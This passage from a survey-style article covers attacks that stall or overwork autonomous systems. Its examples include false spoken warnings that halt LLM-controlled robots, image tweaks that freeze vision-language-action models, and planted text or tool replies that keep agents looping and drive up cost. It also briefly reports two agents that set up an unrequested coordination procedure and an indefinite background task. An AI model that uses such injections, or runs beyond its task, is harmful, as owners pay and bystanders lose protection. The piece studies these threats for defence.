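That test left the sensors intact, but a real attacker would probably trigger the alarm by corrupting one. Dash and colleagues also added all their errors in software, even on the real vehicles, so nobody has shown that SpecGuard withstands false signals sent by radio. They ran only 20 missions on each real vehicle. Most tests corrupted one type of sensor at a time, and when the researchers attacked GPS and the gyroscope together, SpecGuard failed to prevent violations in 24% of cases. The errors followed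 fixed patterns (constant, rising or falling), and the researchers did not train a new attacker against the finished controller, which is the test that KataGo's defences had failed.

SpecGuard also relies on a separate detector, whose mistakes the study did not measure. If the detector misses the attack, the controller never takes over. The 3DR Solo had the same weakness, because attackers could keep its failsafe off even though it was effective once on.

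### Letting a language model choose where to land

A drone under attack sometimes has to land before finishing its flight. Existing recovery software sends it to a safe area chosen before take-off, which may since have filled with people. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano et al., 2025) proposes that a language model able to interpret images should choose the area during the flight. In the paper's example, the drone's camera shows four buildings, two with crowds on the roof, and the model has to pick an empty one.

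The model would not fly the drone. It would pass the chosen area to a conventional controller, which would handle the manoeuvre with established mathematics. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues had already developed such a controller. One of their cases is a drone that receives false GPS readings of its altitude, descends because it appears to be too high, and would eventually land. The controller notices that the readings do not match the drone's own commands and returns it to a safe height using predictions from physics. (Iran has claimed that it used a cyberattack to force down an American surveillance drone, which inspired the example.)

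The researchers designed the language-model part but reported no results for it, and they left the evaluation of the whole system to future work. They planned a separate verifier because the model might choose a place that was unsafe or that the drone couldn't reach. They also planned to shrink the model so it could run quickly on board.

The researchers acknowledged that attackers might abuse the recovery system itself. Their proposed protection hides different parts of the model's input in turn, runs the model on each version and combines the answers, so that a small malicious change should affect only a few of the answers. It is unknown whether this would work on a live camera feed. With this design, the scene below the drone would influence where it lands, and other people can alter that scene.

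### The minimal risk condition

Robotaxis have a similar failsafe. When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it is meant to reach a stable, stopped state, which the engineering body SAE International calls a *minimal risk condition*. The car may pull over, or stop in its lane if it can't do better.

Stopping is usually safe for the car and its passengers, but it may not be for an ambulance behind the car or a person underneath it. Before it stops completely, a robotaxi can send a question to a remote employee, who looks at the camera images and helps the software choose what to do. In San Francisco, these arrangements were tested by deliberate disruption in the traffic-cone protests of 2023, and by accidents in the Cruise collision later that year and the Waymo stoppages of December 2025.

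In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped until somebody removed the cone. The group was protesting against plans to expand the service, which state regulators approved the following month. This denial of service required one cheap object and no software access or technical knowledge, but it worked on only one car at a time and a passer-by could undo it.

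On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later said its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic would have been reasonable.

The pull-over manoeuvre was a recovery mechanism, but it caused further injury because it was based on a wrong diagnosis. Vehicles usually can't undo a mistaken step the way software agents often can. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, cites this irreversibility as a reason to treat recovery as a separate property from robustness. A car that is good at avoiding accidents may still respond badly after one.

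California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay still after a collision like this one. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that switched on their hazard lights and stopped at dark traffic signals. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

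According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But a car occasionally sent a request for a person to confirm that its choice was safe. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

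A small calculation shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 10. Nobody waits long. If an outage raises the rate to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after a quarter of an hour 150 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, probably at a junction. (The figures are invented, as Waymo did not publish its own.)

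The cars normally need help at different times, but the power cut affected them all at once. An attacker who could make many cars uncertain at the same time would cause the same backlog without interfering with the remote staff.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the outage also affected mobile phone networks, and a robotaxi that has lost its connection can't reach its remote helpers, however many there are. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections. In an earthquake or a large fire, both problems could occur together, leaving hundreds of stopped cars on roads that rescuers need.

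Waymo said it paused its service as officials urged people to stay off the streets, and that it directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in groups. But Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company to ask it to remove the cars immediately, after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles, the San Francisco Standard (2025) reports. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors said he would call for a hearing.

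Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. More decisive cars should send fewer requests, which addresses the cause of the backlog more directly than hiring staff for a rare event would. But the cars now become less cautious when they receive a message about a power cut, so Waymo has to make sure that nobody else can send one.

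### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, also by accident. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge in the holiday traffic, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Better advice from a remote employee would not have moved a car with an empty battery. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter to the state. It also describes a passenger who was in danger because the Waymo stayed stopped during an attack by vandals.

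In November, a Waymo car failed to recognise a police blockade on a San Francisco freeway and did not stop. Nobody was hurt, but the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to suspend all its freeway service, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. Within a single year, Waymo had trouble both for stopping too readily and for not stopping. Making the cars quicker to stop would reduce failures to stop but increase unnecessary stops, a trade-off similar to that of a drone's sensitivity setting.

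Deliberate blocking also continued, with a case in Denver. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man who pulls his car in front of a Waymo, surrounds the Waymo with cones and throws eggs at it. The software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter, so the car does not move. Waymo has attributed at least 30 incidents to him and asked for his prosecution, according to *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver*.

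Tangermann reports that the man threw eggs at Waymos seven times in October, costing the company about $2,000 in total. His motive is unknown. The district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime, but it was still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to make him stop.

A technical fix is harder to find. Waymo could teach its cars to drive past cones in some circumstances, but road crews and police use the same cones to protect people, and a car cannot check who put one down. A remote employee might recognise the trick from the camera images, but would still have to find a route out for the car.

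## Robots halted by false safety warnings

A robot that listens for spoken warnings should stop when someone shouts one, but an attacker can play a recording of the same words. The robot has trouble telling a real warning from a false one, much as a Waymo cannot tell who put a cone in front of it. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measures how often false warnings stop robots controlled by language models, and whether better instructions to the model prevent these stops.

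Halting a robot with false safety warnings is called *semantic denial of service* because the attack works through the meaning of words. Most denial of service attacks overload a computer, but this one gives it no extra work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, makes the same distinction and calls halting a robot this way "denial of action". A monitor that looks for unusual processor load would probably miss the attack.

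### From microphone to action

A voice-controlled robot's microphone records everything within range, and speech-to-text software transcribes it, cleaning up noise and hesitations. The robot puts the transcript into a prompt with a camera image, its current task and the conversation so far. A language model then chooses an action, such as fetching an object, alerting a person or stopping, and ordinary control software carries it out.

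Transcribing a spoken warning removes most of the cues a person would use to judge it, such as where the voice comes from, whether it belongs to a colleague and whether it sounds like a loudspeaker. The model receives only the words, so a false warning can be identical to a true one. The model can compare the words with the camera image, but in these tests it had no readings from the robot's motors, so it could not check claims about them.

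The attacker only needs the robot to pick up the false warning, and doesn't have to know which model it uses or persuade that model to break a rule. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that anyone close enough to play a recording could also unplug the robot or stand in its way, so a single hidden loudspeaker adds little to what a vandal can already do. They are more concerned about online transcription services, because someone who broke into one could send false warnings to a whole fleet.

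*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested much of the same route on a simulated wheeled robot. Dorzhiev generated speech containing malicious instructions, transcribed it with standard software and passed the text to the robot's language model. The instructions worked despite transcription errors.

### A simulated home robot

Steinberg and Gal tested four models that can interpret images: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They used no physical robot. In each trial, the model received one moment from a household task, with an AI-generated picture of the room, and had to choose among 25 actions. In the attack trials, the transcript also contained a short false warning in everyday language. They did not tune the warnings to any model, so an attacker who did might have more success.

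The researchers gave the model speech in three ways. In the first, the operator's words and everyone else's arrived in one transcript. In the second, the transcript marked the operator as verified and other speakers as unknown, as if a voice-recognition system had checked each voice. In the third, the operator's instructions arrived separately as text, and the transcript held only the surrounding speech.

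The model also received one of seven sets of standing instructions. One set contained no defence and described speech as trustworthy. The other six each contained instructions to handle warnings more carefully.

The study reports two measures. The *hard-stop rate* is the share of trials in which the robot stops. The *disruption rate* also includes trials in which it needlessly alerts a person, or acknowledges the warning but does nothing towards its task. If a robot stops in 10 of 100 trials, needlessly alerts a person in another 5, and acknowledges the warning but does nothing further in another 20, its hard-stop rate is 10% and its disruption rate is 35%.

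### What the defensive prompts achieved

The table averages the four models' results for the five warnings that stopped them most often.

| Instruction to the model | Hard stops | All disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Become cautious and ask a person instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
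| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for several consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% |

Undefended robots stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials without a false warning, so the attack caused nearly all of the 67.6% stop rate. Telling the model to obey only the registered operator hardly helped, because it can't recognise a voice from a transcript.

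The last two prompts reduced hard stops much more than total disruption, which fell from 72.1% to 40.9%, because robots that no longer stopped often did something else unproductive. Qwen3-VL is the extreme case. When told to distrust audio, it stopped in only 10% of trials but acknowledged the warning in another 88%, for a total disruption rate of 98%. It typically used up the turn by noting the warning and explaining that the robot would not act on it.

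The attack did not cause all of that 98%, because Qwen3-VL often acknowledged things needlessly even without an attack. It is unclear how often. The paper attributes 31.5 percentage points of the disruption to the attack, which implies a rate of 66.5% without one, but elsewhere it gives ranges of 9.8–59.8% and 5–25% for the same model. The other three models had lower disruption rates with this prompt, at 5% for Gemini-3-Flash, 26.7% for GPT-5-Nano and 34% for InternVL3.5.

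An acknowledgement also does less damage than a stop, because it takes up only one decision before the robot can carry on. If a robot makes a decision every five seconds and receives one false warning a minute, it loses about a twelfth of its working time. Continuous warnings could still keep it from getting anything done, and the owner might not notice, since a robot that keeps replying doesn't look broken.

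The robots kept stopping for false warnings over conversations of four turns, where each model could see its own earlier replies. Without defenses, Qwen3-VL stopped in 87% of the turns that contained a warning, InternVL3.5 in 78.2%, and GPT-5-Nano in 24.2%. The prompt telling models to distrust audio nearly eliminated hard stops for three of the models, but between 31% and 79% of these turns still ended in some disruption.

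### The cost of ignoring warnings

A prompt that makes a robot ignore false warnings can make it ignore true ones too. When told to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%, rates too low for people to work safely beside the robots. Steinberg and Gal do not report how often the undefended robots responded to the same hazards, so how much the prompt reduced their responses is uncertain.

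A model that can judge warnings only by their text will inevitably act on some false ones or ignore some true ones. If a true and a false warning have the same text and the rest of the prompt is identical, the model will act on both equally often. Rewording the prompt can raise or lower that rate, but it can't make the model treat the two warnings differently.

The right rate depends on how many warnings are true. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *M* the cost of ignoring a true one and *S* the cost of stopping for a false one. Stopping is worthwhile when

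*pM > (1 − p)S*

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever more than about one warning in 1,000 is true. Few people in an ordinary home shout warnings as a joke, so the robot should stop every time there.

An attacker can lower *p*, however, by playing false warnings. Suppose the robot hears one true warning a year and a false one every minute. Only about one warning in 526,000 is then true, and by this calculation the robot should ignore them all, including the true one. The attacker therefore either stops the robot or makes it ignore real danger. To avoid both outcomes, the robot needs evidence that helps it tell true warnings from false ones. The camera provides a little of this evidence. The prompt that told models to use the camera cut hard stops by more than half on average, but it raised InternVL3.5's from 45% to 71%.

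### Several warnings from one source

Safety engineers treat two independent warnings as stronger evidence than one, and the four models appeared to do the same even when one attacker had sent both. The models stopped in 66–97% of trials when they received two different warnings, compared with 36–75% when they received the same warning twice.

The models' written explanations fit this account. When models stopped after two different warnings, they cited more than one kind of signal in 63% of cases, often as signs of the same emergency. When they stopped after a repeated warning, they did so in 46% of cases, and many times mentioned the repetition instead.

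Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of a hazard at a given moment are 1 to 100, and that a warning is ten times as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't. One warning raises the odds to 1 to 10. A second, independent warning raises them to 1 to 1, which easily justifies stopping. But if the same loudspeaker always plays both warnings, the second adds no information and the odds stay at 1 to 10. The robot can't tell from a transcript whether the warnings are independent, and it mistakenly counts one source twice, as did the machine whose two alarms shared one radio channel.

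The effect may be smaller than the paper suggests. It describes different warnings as two to eight times as effective as repeated ones, but in its main comparison of two warnings, the ratio ranges from barely above 1 for Gemini-3-Flash to about 2 for Qwen3-VL. Confirmation is also not the only possible explanation, because a more varied set of warnings is more likely to include one that a particular model is sensitive to. Steinberg and Gal tested this by comparing sets of similar warnings with mixed sets. The mixed sets stopped the robots only 3 to 8 percentage points more often. They present confirmation as a hypothesis and say that establishing it would require studying the models' internals.

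Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the prompt with the fewest hard stops. That prompt instructed the robot to wait for several consistent warnings, which filters out a single misheard word, but an attacker who can keep talking can simply repeat the false warning.

### A model without its safety training

Developers train language models to be careful, so it would be natural to blame that training for the needless stops. Steinberg and Gal tested this with a public version of Qwen3-VL from which someone had removed the parts of the network associated with safety training. Across all the warnings and prompts, the modified model stopped in 14.5% of trials and the original in 13.8%. (Both figures are far below 67.6% because they include the defensive prompts and the warnings that rarely worked.)

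The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from a general habit of following instructions, which safety training reinforces but does not create. A model that has learned to follow instructions will tend to stop when told to. Removing the safety training therefore gave no protection, and it made the robot much worse at its job. Under most prompts, the modified model's disruption rate was 65–95% even without an attack.

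The researchers note that they tested only one model. The removal technique comes from research into how models refuse harmful requests, so it could leave other kinds of caution learned in training intact. The result is good evidence that the attack works without refusal training, but weaker evidence about where the tendency to stop comes from.

### Defences outside the language model

Steinberg and Gal argue that designers should stop relying on the language model to decide whether a spoken warning is real. They suggest verifying speakers before transcription, adding *hardware interlocks* (safety circuits that can stop a machine whatever its main software is doing), and running a hazard detector that the language model does not control. They tested none of these defenses. Other researchers have since tested systems similar to each one, but not against false safety warnings.

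For speaker verification to work, software outside the model would have to act on the speaker labels. The second of the three routing arrangements just labeled the attacker's words in the transcript as coming from an unknown speaker. This clearly helped only InternVL3.5. The other three models stopped about as often as they did without labels, or slightly more often.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, built a filter of this kind for voice assistants. It separates overlapping voices, compares them, and blocks the request if a second voice differs from the user's and says something meaningful. Across ten types of attack, it reduced the average success rate from about 49% to 14%. It rarely flagged harmless requests on a bus or in a park, but it flagged 14% of them against cafeteria noise and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. Liu and colleagues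 say it is also less reliable against a recording or a good imitation of the user's own voice.

If a robot uses speaker verification to block strangers' voices, it would also block warnings from visitors and passers-by, who may be the first to see a danger. Anyone should be able to give a warning, so speaker verification is better suited to commands about the robot's task, which only a few people should give.

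*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that gives a robot a digitally signed mission listing the permitted actions, objects, places and times. The robot's language model can propose any action, but a separate program rejects any outside the mission. Nothing the robot overhears can change the mission. In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the program rejected all of them.

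Stopping is harder to handle this way. Chepuri and Srivastava list false emergencies among the threats, but the attacks they tested changed details like the destination or the object to collect. Their design allows a mission to authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or asking for help. If a mission does so, a false warning can lead the model to request one of these actions, which the program will approve.

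In one of the researchers' early tests, a robot had permission to return to base, but the mission did not require its battery to be low first, so the program approved an unnecessary return. After the researchers added that condition, the program rejected the same request. Designers could tie other recovery actions to trusted measurements, though they would have to decide what the robot should do about a danger its sensors cannot detect.

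A hardware interlock can stop a robot without relying on speech. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, put a humanoid robot in a small work area with one open side. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded that side. The curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to an industrial safety controller that sent the robot a wireless command to stop. With protection like this, a designer could let the language model ignore spoken warnings without making people depend on its judgment, at least for the dangers the curtain covers.

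The wireless link is fail-closed, so the robot stops if it loses contact. Ding and colleagues cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Safety engineers want this behavior, but it also lets an attacker stop the robot by jamming the link. The researchers have not yet measured how often the system stops the robot needlessly.

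Humanoids also complicate interlocks. Industrial machines usually stop safely when a circuit cuts their power, but a walking robot would fall over. It has to keep balancing after it stops, and the software that controls its balance has not yet been certified as safe. Feng and colleagues also argue for hardware safeguards beneath the language model, because checking text cannot establish whether a movement is physically safe. Such an interlock is easier to install around a fixed work area than in a home, where the robot and people share every room.

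A separate hazard detector could check a spoken warning against other sensors, but only if the attacker can't falsify those too. Dorzhiev fed false distance readings into his simulated robot, and in every trial the language model changed course or stopped as he intended. In one version, the robot stopped even though the path ahead was clear, because the readings showed obstacles almost everywhere else. This attack required access to the robot's internal network, which is harder than getting within earshot. Dorzhiev notes that authenticating messages on that network would prevent the attack, but that robots commonly run without authentication.

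He also tested a filter that inspects text before it reaches the model. It blocked every attack of a known type and none of 20 harmless commands, but missed 10.2% of attacks with disguised wording. The filter checks for signs of tampering, such as an instruction to disregard earlier orders. A false safety warning worded like a real one contains no such signs, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block real warnings.

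### Robots frozen by an altered image

An attacker can also stop a robot by altering its camera images. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The attack slightly changes an image so that the model produces its signal for "finished" or "do nothing", whatever the user asked for. Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, this froze the robot in 76.2% of trials on average. Random changes of the same size almost never worked on two of the models, and worked 8.3% of the time on the third.

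The altered image leaves the robot as idle as a false warning would, but it contains no warning for the model to reason about, so neither speaker verification nor a more sceptical prompt would help. The attack is also much harder to carry out, because the attacker needs full access to the model's internals and control over what the robot's camera receives. Wang and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

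An altered image that freezes a robot arm tends to keep working because any camera mounted on the arm stays still. The robot then remains stuck, as in the basins of attraction that Behzadan and Munir described. If the attack instead makes the arm move wrongly, the camera moves too, and the image soon stops working.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 records of defences for robots that run on foundation models and found them concentrated on checking actions and monitoring the robot as it moves. Such checks can block a dangerous movement, but standing still rarely breaks a rule. A monitor would have to detect that the robot should be making progress and isn't, which can be hard because a frozen robot can look like one that has finished its task.

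## Software agents kept working after the task is done

Unlike a frozen robot, a software agent can fail by continuing to work on a task it has already finished. An attacker can cause this by making finished work look incomplete, and the agent's owner pays for the extra steps.

### How an agent decides to stop

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways language-model agents decide that a task is complete. Some agents use self-assessment, in which the model judges whether it has reached the goal. Others stop when the model writes a final answer or requests no more tools. The third way is an outside check, such as a software test, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval.

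In the earlier example, an agent copies a supplier's new prices into a catalogue. With self-assessment, the model reviews its work and judges whether any prices are left to copy. In the second design, the run ends once the model reports that the catalogue is up to date instead of calling the database tool again. With an outside test, an ordinary program compares the supplier's price list with the catalogue.

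The first two methods rely on how the model interprets all the text it is given, including the supplier's page and the owner's instructions. If the page makes a complete list appear incomplete, the model may keep searching for the rest. Waiting for the tool calls to end has the same weakness, because the model decides whether to make another call based on the same text.

An outside test is harder for an attacker to influence, provided it doesn't read data the attacker controls. However, such a test can be hard to write. A program can compare two price lists, but it can't easily judge whether a market report is thorough enough. According to Xu and colleagues, the vast majority of agents in production rely on the first two methods.

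### Malfunctions instead of harmful actions

Early language-model agents often got stuck without any attacker. One of their most common failures was repeating the same command until they reached a step limit. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to cause such failures on purpose by making some agents repeat an action and others carry out a harmless action unrelated to the task. In several scenarios, more than 80% of tasks failed.

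When the researchers tested language models as detectors, these attacks were harder for the models to recognise than earlier ones that involved openly harmful actions. An instruction to transfer money looks suspicious by itself, and the bank will probably require authorisation. A repeated search or an irrelevant email looks ordinary, so a check can recognise the problem only by comparing the action with the task and with what the agent has already done.

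The basic version of the attack put the attacker's text in the user's instructions, which requires more access than most attackers have. The agents also ran on models from 2024 or earlier, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to current models.

### False signals about progress

Xu and colleagues studied an attacker with less access. This attacker can change a page, document or tool that the agent will read, but cannot see the agent's instructions or watch it work, and knows only roughly what kind of task it has. The planted text gave the agent false signals about its progress, so finished work seemed unfinished.

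The tests covered eight models and 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose tasks require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. With injections written in advance, the agents took 2.33 times their normal number of steps on average. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers also built a program that tailored the injection to each agent and task. It measured the agent's tendencies in eight short runs, wrote the text, and revised it after each failure. This raised the average step amplification to 3.57, with a peak of 25. The program found text that more than doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of the combinations of agent and task, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed injection for each agent.

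An attacker could not easily repeat the adaptive attack against a stranger's agent. The attacking program had up to 20 rounds per task and could read the agent's reasoning after a failed attempt, so an attacker would need a similar agent to practise on, as the Go researchers had. The fixed injections are closer to what most attackers could do.

The experiments used simulated tools, so broken links and other accidents could not distort the comparison. The simulation also meant that the study measured how long agents continued, not whether their answers were right. In ordinary use, a rate limit or an impatient user might stop an agent before its run reached 25 times the normal length.

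Agents were harder to keep running on tasks with checkable answers. One type of false signal multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematical ones. An agent that can check a calculation has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the attacker's text. Agents had less to check their answers against on open-ended questions, such as those about history.

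### Tools that make a correct answer expensive

An attacker who controls a tool can make an agent use much more computation without changing the result. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Max Tokens* with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The altered tools withheld the real result until the agent had made a series of long, pointless calls, then returned it unchanged.

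The researchers measured the attack's effect in *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers usually bill for. In the largest increase, 658-fold, the attack raised the model Mistral Large's output on one query from 87 tokens to 57,255. The attack worked and the agent still solved the user's task in 76–96% of queries, depending on the model and test set. Without the attack, the agents solved 84–100%.

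The 658-fold increase is so large partly because the normal query was so short. Across the six models, attacked queries averaged between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, while normal queries averaged between 87 and 1,298. For the model with the longest normal queries, token use increased only 66-fold. An owner's bill depends more on the absolute number of tokens than on the ratio.

The attack also roughly halved the speed of other users' unrelated work on the same machines, because the long conversations filled the graphics processors' memory.

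Earlier attacks of this kind made a model write or reason at length within one reply, which can also delay a safety check, but the maximum reply length limited how much text the model could generate. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues got past that limit by spreading the text over several tool calls. They needed only a handful of calls, so limiting only the number of steps would barely have restricted the attack.

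Detection also worked badly. The researchers tried a prompt asking the model to review its own behaviour, and two safety classifiers that read the whole interaction. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, although they often flagged an older attack that made models reason about irrelevant problems. The classifiers check for unsafe content, and these conversations contained none. A filter for unnatural text also failed, because the altered tool descriptions and replies read like ordinary ones.

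The experiments used a simulated agent and queries that needed only one tool. A more realistic test found much smaller increases. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Clawdrain*, a study using a real provider and the open-source agent software OpenClaw, increased token use 6–7 times, or about 9 times in the failure that used the most tokens. It also describes *Overthinking loops in agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), in which tools that led back to one another increased token use by up to 142 times.

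### Why later steps cost more

A language model does not remember the previous call. The program around it usually sends the whole conversation again each time, including every earlier tool response, and the provider charges for reading it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues give a formula for the total. If the first call contains *P* tokens and each tool response adds *T*, the input over *N* calls is

*N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2*

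The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. The table shows this growth for an agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and receives 1,000 more from each tool call, at an invented price of $2 per million input tokens.

| Call | Tokens read in this call | Total tokens read so far | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0.004 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.13 |
| 30 | 31,000 | 495,000 | $0.99 |
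| 60 | 61,000 | 1,890,000 | $3.78 |

An attacker who stretches this task from 10 calls to 60 multiplies the number of steps by 6 but the cost by 29. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. The two grow more proportionally when the starting instructions are long and the tool responses are short, which may be why Xu and colleagues measured only 3.93 times the tokens for 3.57 times the steps.

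Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the responses of a tool that the owner has already approved. The attacker pads the responses with useless text and encourages further calls. The 69 attacked sessions that the researchers could price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Nine harmless sessions each cost less than three cents, though they had a different task.

Most of the extra cost came from making the agent run for more turns. Among sessions of four turns, attacked ones cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as harmless ones. This helps defenders, because limiting the number of turns is easier than recognising padding.

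The published figures for these attacks count different things, so they cannot rank the attacks by severity.

| Study | What the figure counts | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Steps, compared with the same task without an attack | 3.57 times on average, 25 at most |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | Tokens written, compared with the same query without an attack | Up to 658 times |
| *Overthinking loops in agents* | Tokens | Up to 142 times |
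| *Clawdrain* | Tokens | 6–7 times, about 9 in the costliest failure |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Tokens read in a whole session, compared with its own first call | Up to 14,293 times |

An agent reads far more over any long session than in its first call, so the last figure does not mean that an attack cost 14,293 times as much as normal work.

An owner can reduce the cost by sending less of the history. In the same study, keeping all old tool responses in full cost 21–36% more than deleting or shortening them. But agents that lost the old responses finished only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When an ordinary program replaced the responses with short summaries of the facts, agents finished 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another.

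### Agents that keep each other busy

One agent's output can be another agent's input, so an attack can spread through a group. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a message that kept the receiving agent busy and that the agent also passed on to its neighbours. The paper counted an agent as blocked when it kept producing the same useless response. In principle, the message could reach any agent connected to the first one, even through several others.

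In groups of three agents, the message blocked 63–100% of them on average, depending on the model and the software connecting the agents. In groups of ten, it blocked 30–92%. In a freer simulation, where six agents talked to each other, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others of that generation or older, and newer ones might refuse to pass the message on. Zhou, Li and colleagues left defences to later work.

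Agents can also keep each other busy without a malicious message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Two of the agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their alarmed owner shut one down, but a person turned out to have been prompting them every few messages.

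The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone other than their owner asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to keep replying to each other, and they continued for at least nine days. They also designed a coordination procedure that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a background task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as a single attacked query in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The waste was small enough that an owner who watched only for sudden spikes in spending would probably have missed it.

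In another attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for messages from a second copy of itself and started posting its source code for comparison. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation, so not every loop needs outside intervention.

### Finding loops that have no limit

Most of the popular software for building agents can limit the number of steps an agent takes, but developers may switch the limit off or put it in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that checks an agent's code for such mistakes before the agent runs.

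IAL-Scan first maps the code's model calls, tool calls, exits and limits, including connections that the agent software creates implicitly. It then searches the map for cycles that could repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the conversation. It ignores any cycle that is fully covered by a firm limit. An exit that depends on what the model writes does not count as a limit, and neither does a cap on one agent in a loop that runs through several, since each agent can stay within its own cap while the group continues.

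Hou and colleagues ran the detector on 6,549 public projects. The first stage found 340 suspicious cycles, and a language model reduced these to 74 alerts. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, so about 8% of the alerts were false alarms. In one sample assistant from NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty reply, the program added a correction to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on retries. Fourteen of the confirmed cases were group conversations without a limit on turns.

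It is harder to tell how many loops the program missed. The researchers found seven missed loops by checking alerts from two other methods, but they did not search all the remaining code. Results also varied between runs because the language model filtered inconsistently. Three runs covered 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. Without the language model, the program covered all 68 but also raised 272 false alarms.

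The scan detects only missing limits, not text that misleads an agent about its progress. An agent with a sound limit can still waste every step the limit allows.

### What limits stop and what they interrupt

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested limits enforced by a program outside the model. Before each model call, the program checks the size of the input, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the money spent. If any of these is too high, the program blocks the call. The model doesn't make this decision, so false signals about progress can't override the limits.

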